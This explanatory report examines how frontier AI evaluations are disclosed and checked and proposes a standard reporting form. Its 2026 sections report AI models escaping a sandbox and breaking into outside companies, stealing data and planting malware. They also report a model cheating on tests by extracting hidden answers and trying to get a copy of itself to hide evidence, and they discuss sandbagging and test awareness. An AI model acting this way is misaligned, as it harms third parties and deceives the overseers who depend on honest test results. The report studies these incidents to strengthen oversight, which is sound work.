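# Mandatory disclosure and third-party oversight of frontier AI evaluations

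## How frontier AI models are tested and who sees the results

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Only a few companies build these models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and they also do most of the testing. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, it may test whether a model can find a security flaw in a web browser, or whether it will help a user who asks how to make a chemical weapon. The developer runs the test, interprets the result and decides how much to include in the system card, the report it publishes with the model.

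Whether the law should take part of that decision away from developers is now under debate. Under one proposal, developers would have a legal duty to document their evaluations in a standard form, and independent assessors would check what they wrote. These assessors include evaluators, who run or review tests of a model, and auditors, who check a company's claims and conduct against a stated standard or law. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all undergo stricter outside scrutiny than AI systems do.

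### From training to release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and described its testing in a *System Card* (2026) of more than 190 pages, which makes the model a convenient example. Training began with a mix of web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models. Further training then shaped the result into an assistant. During training, Anthropic saved snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and kept variants such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers measure ability without refusals getting in the way. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign by itself, the finished model refused, while the helpful-only version tried and fell well short.

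Before a model is released, the company holds nearly all the information about it. Staff have the training checkpoints, the training data and the results of each test. Outside assessors have only what the company gives them, and the public may not know that the model exists. Companies have differed in how early they involve outsiders. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes testing only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, as common until recently. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, objects to this timing because companies use models internally long before releasing them, so some of the worst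 failures could happen before any outsider tests the model.

The developer next compares its results with its safety framework, the published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of these kinds. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots during training, then bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend across the earlier snapshots.

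Anthropic applied the lower threshold's protections to Opus 5, though it conceded that nobody can say with full confidence whether a model has passed that threshold. It decided that Opus 5 had not reached the higher threshold. That decision required judgement. On automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, and sometimes slightly better, and Anthropic relied on further evidence that Mythos 5 was still ahead in this field. Anyone who did not take part in weighing that evidence has to rely on the account of those who did to know how close the decision was.

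Outside evaluators also test models, but on a smaller scale. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's hacking skills on simulated networks and examined its behaviour. Newsday (2026) reported that a US executive order allows federal agencies to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees.

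How much an outside evaluator learns depends on its agreement with the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees for a review of the company's 2025 pilot risk report. An evaluator with this access knows more than the public but less than the developer's staff. It may not be free to share what it learns, because developers grant such access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues, who described these contracts, also observed that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

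The public gets its first detailed view of a model's testing on release day. Before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described some of its preparations but saved the details of its testing for the system card. At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

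System cards leave out a lot, but they contain facts that no outsider could have gathered. Anthropic disclosed that its internal monitoring of Opus 5 had caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The company also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its models at once and appear on a separate schedule, so a reader who wants the whole argument about Opus 5 needs both the system card and the Risk Report.

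Developers also change cards after release, and outsiders can follow the changes only if the developer keeps a log. Six days after publishing the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in one passage, according to the changelog in that model's *System Card* (2026). Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, so the correction changed the reported conditions of a test. OpenAI (2026) amended the Astra card twice in September. It first added results from updated versions of its alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A week later it added an appendix on always-on agents that it had built on the model.

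### Disclosure, verification and rating

Three remedies for this imbalance are often proposed together, but they serve different purposes. The first is disclosure, in which the developer publishes an account of its evaluations, as in the Opus 5 system card. Anyone, including a rival laboratory, a journalist or a hostile critic, can read it without permission and look for mistakes. However, readers cannot tell whether the account is complete, and a developer cannot solve that problem by publishing everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

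An outside reviewer can check a developer's claims against evidence that never becomes public. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a Risk Report with a section on whether AI might soon automate AI research. The section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how the company used its own models. The report only summarized the survey results. METR reviewed the section and tried to mark each point where private evidence had informed its conclusions. Members of the public could not have done this themselves, so readers who do not trust Anthropic's account have to trust METR's. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the private evidence out of its report.

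Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) score AI developers on a set of openness indicators. To assess how OpenAI acquires its training data, they used a passage from the company's system card for o3 and o4-mini, which mentions publicly available information, material from partners, and contributions from users, trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave that answer a score of 0. The score shows busy readers that the passage does not count as disclosure, even though it reads like it. Grades also let buyers and insurers compare companies without reading hundreds of pages from each, but they leave out the reasoning behind them. A score for openness does not measure safety, since a company could document a dangerous model very well.

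### Why demand rose in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. One of the models was already publicly available and another was still in testing. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how they used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and reach the internet. Security staff at Hugging Face noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it did too.

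Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor's mistake had connected a test environment to the internet. The models took data in one break-in and left malware in another. Nobody detected the break-ins at the time. Apollo Research concluded that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

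In September, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access". More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

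On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its wording at length. The signatories commit their companies to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment;
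2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls operate as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review noted that it contains no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor. Companies also need not publish the audit reports, so the public may have to rely on their word that they passed. However, the signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

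Anthropic and OpenAI have since let assessors in, on different terms, which critics dispute. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

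### The argument in four claims

The case for legally requiring disclosure and independent checks rests on four claims: important facts about evaluations are hidden, companies will not reveal enough of them voluntarily, independent checking makes disclosures credible, and the loss of secrecy and the delays are tolerable. Each claim could be false even if the others are true. If companies would volunteer the facts anyway, a law would only add paperwork. If checking adds no credibility, requiring companies to publish would work as well and be less burdensome.

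It is easy to show that much information about frontier AI testing is hidden, but the claim that this information is important needs evidence. Brundage and colleagues wrote that public information rarely covers the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Whether findings were softened or withheld would matter to almost any user, insurer or regulator. But the absence of this information from public documents does not prove that companies are burying bad results, and someone would have to examine their internal records to find out.

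The summer's incidents are mixed evidence on whether companies will disclose failures unprompted. Freedman and Hadfield, who support a federal bill to license independent verifiers, argue that the public knows of the break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. The Anthropic case fits this argument well. The company looked for its own failures and reported them, which is better conduct than the argument predicts, but no outside institution would have found them otherwise. The argument is weaker for the Hugging Face incident, where the victim had already noticed something. Voluntary disclosures are also poor evidence about what companies do not disclose. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".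 If the allegation proves true and OpenAI did not disclose most of the others, Freedman and Hadfield's argument will look much stronger.

OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that third-party assessments validate its safety claims and guard against blind spots. But assessors who depend on a developer for contracts and access may not be able to speak freely. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sees a different risk in making assessments mandatory, which is that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment.

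Companies already give financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers access to sensitive files under controlled terms, and Brundage and colleagues see no reason why AI should be different. A pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 offers some early support for their view. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. All four had volunteered, though, and later negotiations were harder. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets,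 before Anthropic became more open.

Politicians worry more about delay than about secrecy. Trump postponed a signing ceremony for an earlier policy similar to the vetting order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. The order he signed less than two weeks later made participation voluntary for developers.

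## What published evaluation reports leave out and what a standard report would contain

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few repeated efforts over several years to count what AI developers leave out. It covers 100 kinds of information about a company's main model, such as the energy used in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Seven of the companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

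The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney shared last place with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a high one. In October 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame still treated the third edition as current and advised readers to interpret the fall cautiously, in an article titled *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

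Comparing scores across years requires care because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter requirements for several indicators and added four companies, including the two in last place. Six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored lower than they had a year earlier, but they also faced a different set of questions. Companies that stopped publishing facts they had once published provide better evidence of a real decline in transparency. The developer AI21 Labs, for example, published figures for the computing power, electricity and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025.

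Only about nine of the 100 indicators concern evaluations, so a company's total score is a poor guide to the quality of its test reports. On those indicators, Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many results but often describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model worked out an answer or had memorized it. Other scorecards give safety tests more weight. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), for example, assigns 25% of its marks to safety evaluation and 2% to the hardware a model runs on.

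Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined individual scores instead of companies. They collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked whether the publisher had given the few settings needed to rerun the test, including the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, they also looked for the harness, meaning the software, tools and settings through which the model runs. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations.

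For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both a developer and an outside party had published results, the outside parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none. Of all pairs, 98.2% had results from only one source. Where several organisations had scored the same model with the same metric, 94 of 181 comparisons differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to random variation, which the threshold doesn't account for.

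These figures cover the whole field, from small open models to frontier ones, and some of the gaps may come from the database. Reuel and colleagues calculated that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation listed on their 28-field form, and they attribute the low figure to gaps in public reporting. However, only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation record for their software to use, so a field could be blank because nobody published the information or because the software did not find it.

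Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, avoided this problem by closely reading three of the most detailed system cards of spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared how the cards reported each chemical and biological benchmark with STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Two analysts separately scored the reporting for most of the tests, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

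Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more cards, and the other seven by none. No card gave a sample question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's ability, or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. The best-documented test in Anthropic's card met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in Google's met 5 of 19.

The companies wrote these cards before STREAM existed, and one of the researchers, McCaslin, helped write the standard. Even so, for most criteria, a company that left out a fact had a direct competitor that published the same kind of fact, so neither cost nor secrecy can easily explain the omission.

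### Selective results and faulty tests

Readers can see when a report omits the settings needed to interpret a score, but they can't see when a company has withheld a score entirely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that some companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, their scores would have differed by chance, so a score chosen this way is likely to be too high. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

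Companies can also choose which tests to mention. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, which covers areas such as fairness and privacy. When these results are missing, readers cannot tell whether the company skipped the tests or left out results it disliked.

Benchmark developers can bias results without meaning to. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. This selection lowers those five models' scores, so a new model of the same ability will appear better.

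A benchmark can reject correct answers for years before anyone notices. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix 500 real software bugs, and a program checks each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which it had picked because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Faulty checks can lower scores, but OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. It audited a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in the same year.

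In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of very hard mathematics problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors it had found in 42% of all its FrontierMath problems. Companies had been quoting scores on the older version for more than a year. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and readers can tell them apart only if each report names the version used.

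In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 and concluded that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they measure. If a disclosure rule only required companies to publish their scores, the public would receive scores affected by the faults those studies describe.

### A standard report, field by field

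STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories, but its first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. A general form would also have to cover tests of coding, hacking, persuasion and behaviour. The table lists twelve fields that a developer could complete for every test and gives the closest match to each in STREAM's checklist.

| Field | What the developer states | Match in STREAM |
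|---|---|---|
| Model version and checkpoint | The exact saved version, and which safeguards were active | Yes |
| Harness | Software, tools, memory and token limits, and who designed them | Partial, under elicitation |
| Effort to draw out ability | Prompts tried, extra training, staff time and computing budget | Partial |
| Number of attempts | Runs per task, and whether the score is the first, average or best | Number of runs |
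| Scoring rule | What counts as correct, who or what graded it, and how results combine | Yes |
| Treatment of cheating | Definition, cases found, and the score under each way of counting them | None |
| Uncertainty | The margin of error and how the testers calculated it | Yes |
| Human baseline | Who took the test, how they performed and under what conditions | Yes, or a reason for having none |
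| Contamination check | Overlap between training data and test questions | None |
| Tests run but not reported | Every test begun, with a reason for each omission | None |
| Who paid | Funding, terms of access, and who could change or block the text | None |
| Decision that followed | The threshold, the decision, its date and who made it | Partial: the conclusion and time allowed for interpretation |

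A standard report would give the model's exact name. Reuel and colleagues found results for "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places, and had to work out which belonged together. Test names are equally imprecise. In their database, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH traces back to results from the company Artificial Analysis on MATH-500, a smaller selection of problems.

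The harness and the testers' effort matter because a model can do more with better tools, more time and better instructions. A developer has good reason to provide these when it wants to advertise a model. But a weak effort produces a reassuring score in a test for dangerous abilities, so the reader needs to know how hard the testers tried. Anthropic's correction of the token limit in the Opus 4.8 system card belongs in this part of the form.

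Allowing repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's score. If a model solves a task in one of every five attempts, it will pass about 89% of the time when it gets ten independent attempts and needs only one success. The 20% figure is more useful to a customer who needs the job done on the first try, but the 89% figure may matter more to a security official, because an attacker can keep trying.

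Reed and colleagues describe a case in which a scoring rule hid an improvement. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used an early variant with one correct choice per question, and its o1 and o3 models both scored 59%. A reader of OpenAI's card would have concluded that o3, the newer model, was no better at this work. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later tested both models under its recommended rule, which requires a model to identify all the correct choices. This time o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

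How testers combine results can matter as much as how they mark each answer. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, gave 18 models 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks. They rephrased each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated working environment. When they counted only the worst response to each item instead of the average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A model that refuses a harmful request in most phrasings has a good average, even though a malicious user needs only one phrasing that works.

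A model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Google's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models on six biological and chemical tests, which showed that it was better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test, so the form needs to include the conditions of the human test as well as the score.

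Without the training data, outsiders can only look for indirect signs of contamination. Truong, Wang and colleagues report in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. That pattern suggests memory more than skill. A developer can search its training data for the questions directly, so contamination is one of the easiest fields to complete, and it is also one of the most informative.

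The list of unreported tests would be the hardest field to trust, because a company that hides a bad result can also leave it off the list. Registering tests before running them would help, but Reuel and colleagues found no link to such a registration for any of the 635 benchmarks in their database. Even an incomplete list would be useful, because an employee or assessor who knew of a missing test could point to a false statement by the company rather than just its silence.

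A standard report needs a separate entry for funding and control because the label "third party" can cover many kinds of relationship. The database of Reuel and colleagues records whether a result comes from the developer, an outsider or both, but it relies on the parties' own descriptions of their relationship. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that builds benchmarks and also sells access or advice could favour its paying clients, even if only subtly. A useful entry would state who paid, what the assessor received, and whether the developer could change or block the text.

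The last field links the test to its purpose. STREAM recommends that a developer state in advance which results would establish or rule out a dangerous ability, and later explain how it reached its overall conclusion. The form would also record what the developer decided. For example, a company might set a threshold of 50%, measure 52%, and release the model because other evidence seemed reassuring. That may be a good decision, but the report should show that the company set the result aside and explain why.

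STREAM includes other items worth copying into a general form, such as a sample question with an answer, predictions about the ability of future models, and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. It also sensibly allows a developer to leave out a detail for security reasons and still satisfy the criterion, provided a third party confirms that detail.

Critics could object that so many fields would produce paperwork that nobody reads. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have been slow to adopt forms they must fill in by hand, so they built software that gathers public information and shows what is missing. They consider an incomplete card useful and give no grades. This keeps the burden low, but software cannot collect facts that only the developer knows, so someone inside the company has to record harness settings, contamination and unreported tests. The next section discusses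 whether the law should require this.

Length is a smaller problem, since a developer can put a plain summary before the detail. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and all the policy specialists wanted clear takeaways because they had little time for technical details. But readers may not understand the limits of a simple display. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to try their dashboard of safety grades, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

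### Reading the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR estimates it from the model's success rate on software tasks of many lengths. The estimate depends heavily on the results from the longest tasks, and there are few of them.

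Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had run on the same harness.

The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

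A headline could use any of these numbers, though the highest is about 24 times the lowest. The entry on cheating explains the difference. Counting cheating attempts as successes gives 270 hours, which is too generous because a model that steals an answer has not shown that it could do the work. The 11.3-hour figure counts them as failures and may be too low, since the model might have been able to do the work without cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

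Other fields also affect how readers would interpret the result. METR used its own harness, and it believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different laboratory might get different results from the same checkpoint. The entry on control would record that METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

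The entry on the decision would show that METR based its overall judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, not on the time horizon. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. Readers can check the trend but have to take the private scores on trust.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve, and the model has to work out the rules for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day OpenAI released Astra. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a second harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the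 model's context, the text it has available while it works.

Both scores are correct, but ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models. Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% in July, so Astra led it by roughly 33 points. Comparing Opus 5 with Astra's higher score would show a lead of 70 points and credit the model with an advantage that came partly from OpenAI's software. The 99.9% is more relevant to what OpenAI's model and software can achieve together, and for a test of dangerous abilities it would be the safer number to plan around. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only with OpenAI's harness.

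For Astra, a reader needs to know which harness the testers used, who designed it and which other models ran on it. A margin of error would not have helped, because the gap between the scores came from the set-up rather than chance. For Sol, however, the margin of error was one of the most informative facts in METR's post. A short form with the same few fields for every test would therefore omit information that readers need for some of them.

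### Publishing the procedure while the questions stay secret

If a developer or an assessor publishes test questions in a full report, the questions may end up in the training data of the next model, which could then score well from memory. Truong and colleagues would therefore publish a test's design but keep its content private. The design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content includes the questions, the answers and the thresholds for a correct response.

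The College Board, which runs the SAT for American college admissions, has for decades kept current questions secret while publishing the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also keeps its test images from the companies whose face recognition software it tests. It runs every product under the same conditions and publishes detailed results.

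AI tests are harder to keep secret than exams for people, because a tester who uses a developer's online service has to send it every question in full, and the developer can store them. Keeping a test secret therefore requires an agreement that the developer will not keep or train on the questions, and probably some way to check that it hasn't.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formal account of why exposure does so much damage. They write the power of a question to distinguish between leading models as

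d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the ability of the best current models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, does not distinguish between models. The term z measures, from 0 to 1, how predictable the question has become, for example because it appeared in training data. The benchmark's validity, B, is the sum of d over all the questions, weighted by importance. The variance of the random error in a score is proportional to 1/B².

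Suppose that publishing the questions raises z from 0 to 0.5 for every question. Validity then falls by half, and the variance of the error quadruples. The score may look as precise as before, but it carries much less information about the model. Publishing the testing procedure does not expose the questions, and it lets outsiders find mistakes in the scoring. Esposito and Zhang conclude that publishing questions lowers validity, while publishing procedures raises it.

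Their model is theoretical, and the separation is slightly less clean than the conclusion suggests. By their definition, z also rises when developers tune a model to a benchmark's format or scoring rule, and developers can learn both from a published procedure. The more practical lesson may be that tests become less useful anyway, because as models improve, c rises and old questions become too easy. The few people able to write harder questions are expensive to hire. Esposito and Zhang expect private benchmark producers to invest too little in this work, because the producers receive only part of its value to society.

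Keeping a test secret also hides its faults, because outsiders cannot find errors in an answer key they cannot read. The errors in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath show how common such faults can be. Wohnig and colleagues suggest replacing a fixed share of the questions in every round and releasing the old ones for inspection. Before a test, the organisers would publish a hash of the questions and answers, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. They would later reveal a random sample, which outsiders could check against the fingerprint. Wohnig and colleagues are promoting their own platform that would use this method, but the method does not depend on it.

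Delayed release would not work for everything, because a test question about making a pathogen more infectious may still be dangerous after ten years. In such cases a developer could publish a sample question with the hazardous details removed, as Reed and colleagues recommend, and let an outside assessor read the rest.

### What a completed form cannot show

A developer could truthfully fill in every field of a standard report for a test that measures the wrong thing. Emmerson and colleagues used judgement to match 19 benchmarks to the broad risk categories in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and they accept that other experts might choose differently. The benchmarks also covered the risks unevenly, so a good grade could mean that a model is safe or that nobody has a good test for the danger in question. Reporting more detail about the existing tests would not show which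 is true.

The form also relies on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere. Eriksson and colleagues describe research showing that developers can make a model underperform on purpose in selected tests, a practice known as sandbagging. A model might also change its behaviour without being told to if it recognises that it is in a test. A low score on a dangerous task would then be a poor guide to the model's abilities, and good behaviour a poor guide to how it will act outside the test, even if the form correctly reported the harness, the number of attempts and the margin of error.

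METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. A developer could report how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. This would be useful, but it would miss cases in which the model recognised a test without writing that down. A lower number for the next model could mean that it recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often.

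METR reaches the same conclusion about misbehaviour in general. It found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because the cheating suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse conduct. It might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR does not believe an ordinary pre-release test can rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

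## What current laws require developers to disclose

In September 2025 California became the first US state to require developers of frontier models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, followed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. In its analysis, a State Assembly committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

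New York and Illinois have since copied most of its wording in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), respectively. Many of the same companies also have duties under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set national rules but is still a bill.

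The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A developer can therefore leave tests for bias or bad medical advice out of its reports without breaking these laws. The EU code covers similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation of people.

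### The laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | What the public sees | What only an authority sees | When | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most safety duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; report on each model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Model report by release; summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
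| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Framework "in detail"; report on each model | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Framework; report on each model, with machine-readable summaries; redacted audit report | As in New York | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
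| EU AI Act and code | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and Model Report where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and Model Report; incident reports | Model Report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
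| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations; higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending over three years | Framework; report on each model; redacted audit and assessment reports | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Model report by release; summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours | Not in force; framework due a year after enactment |

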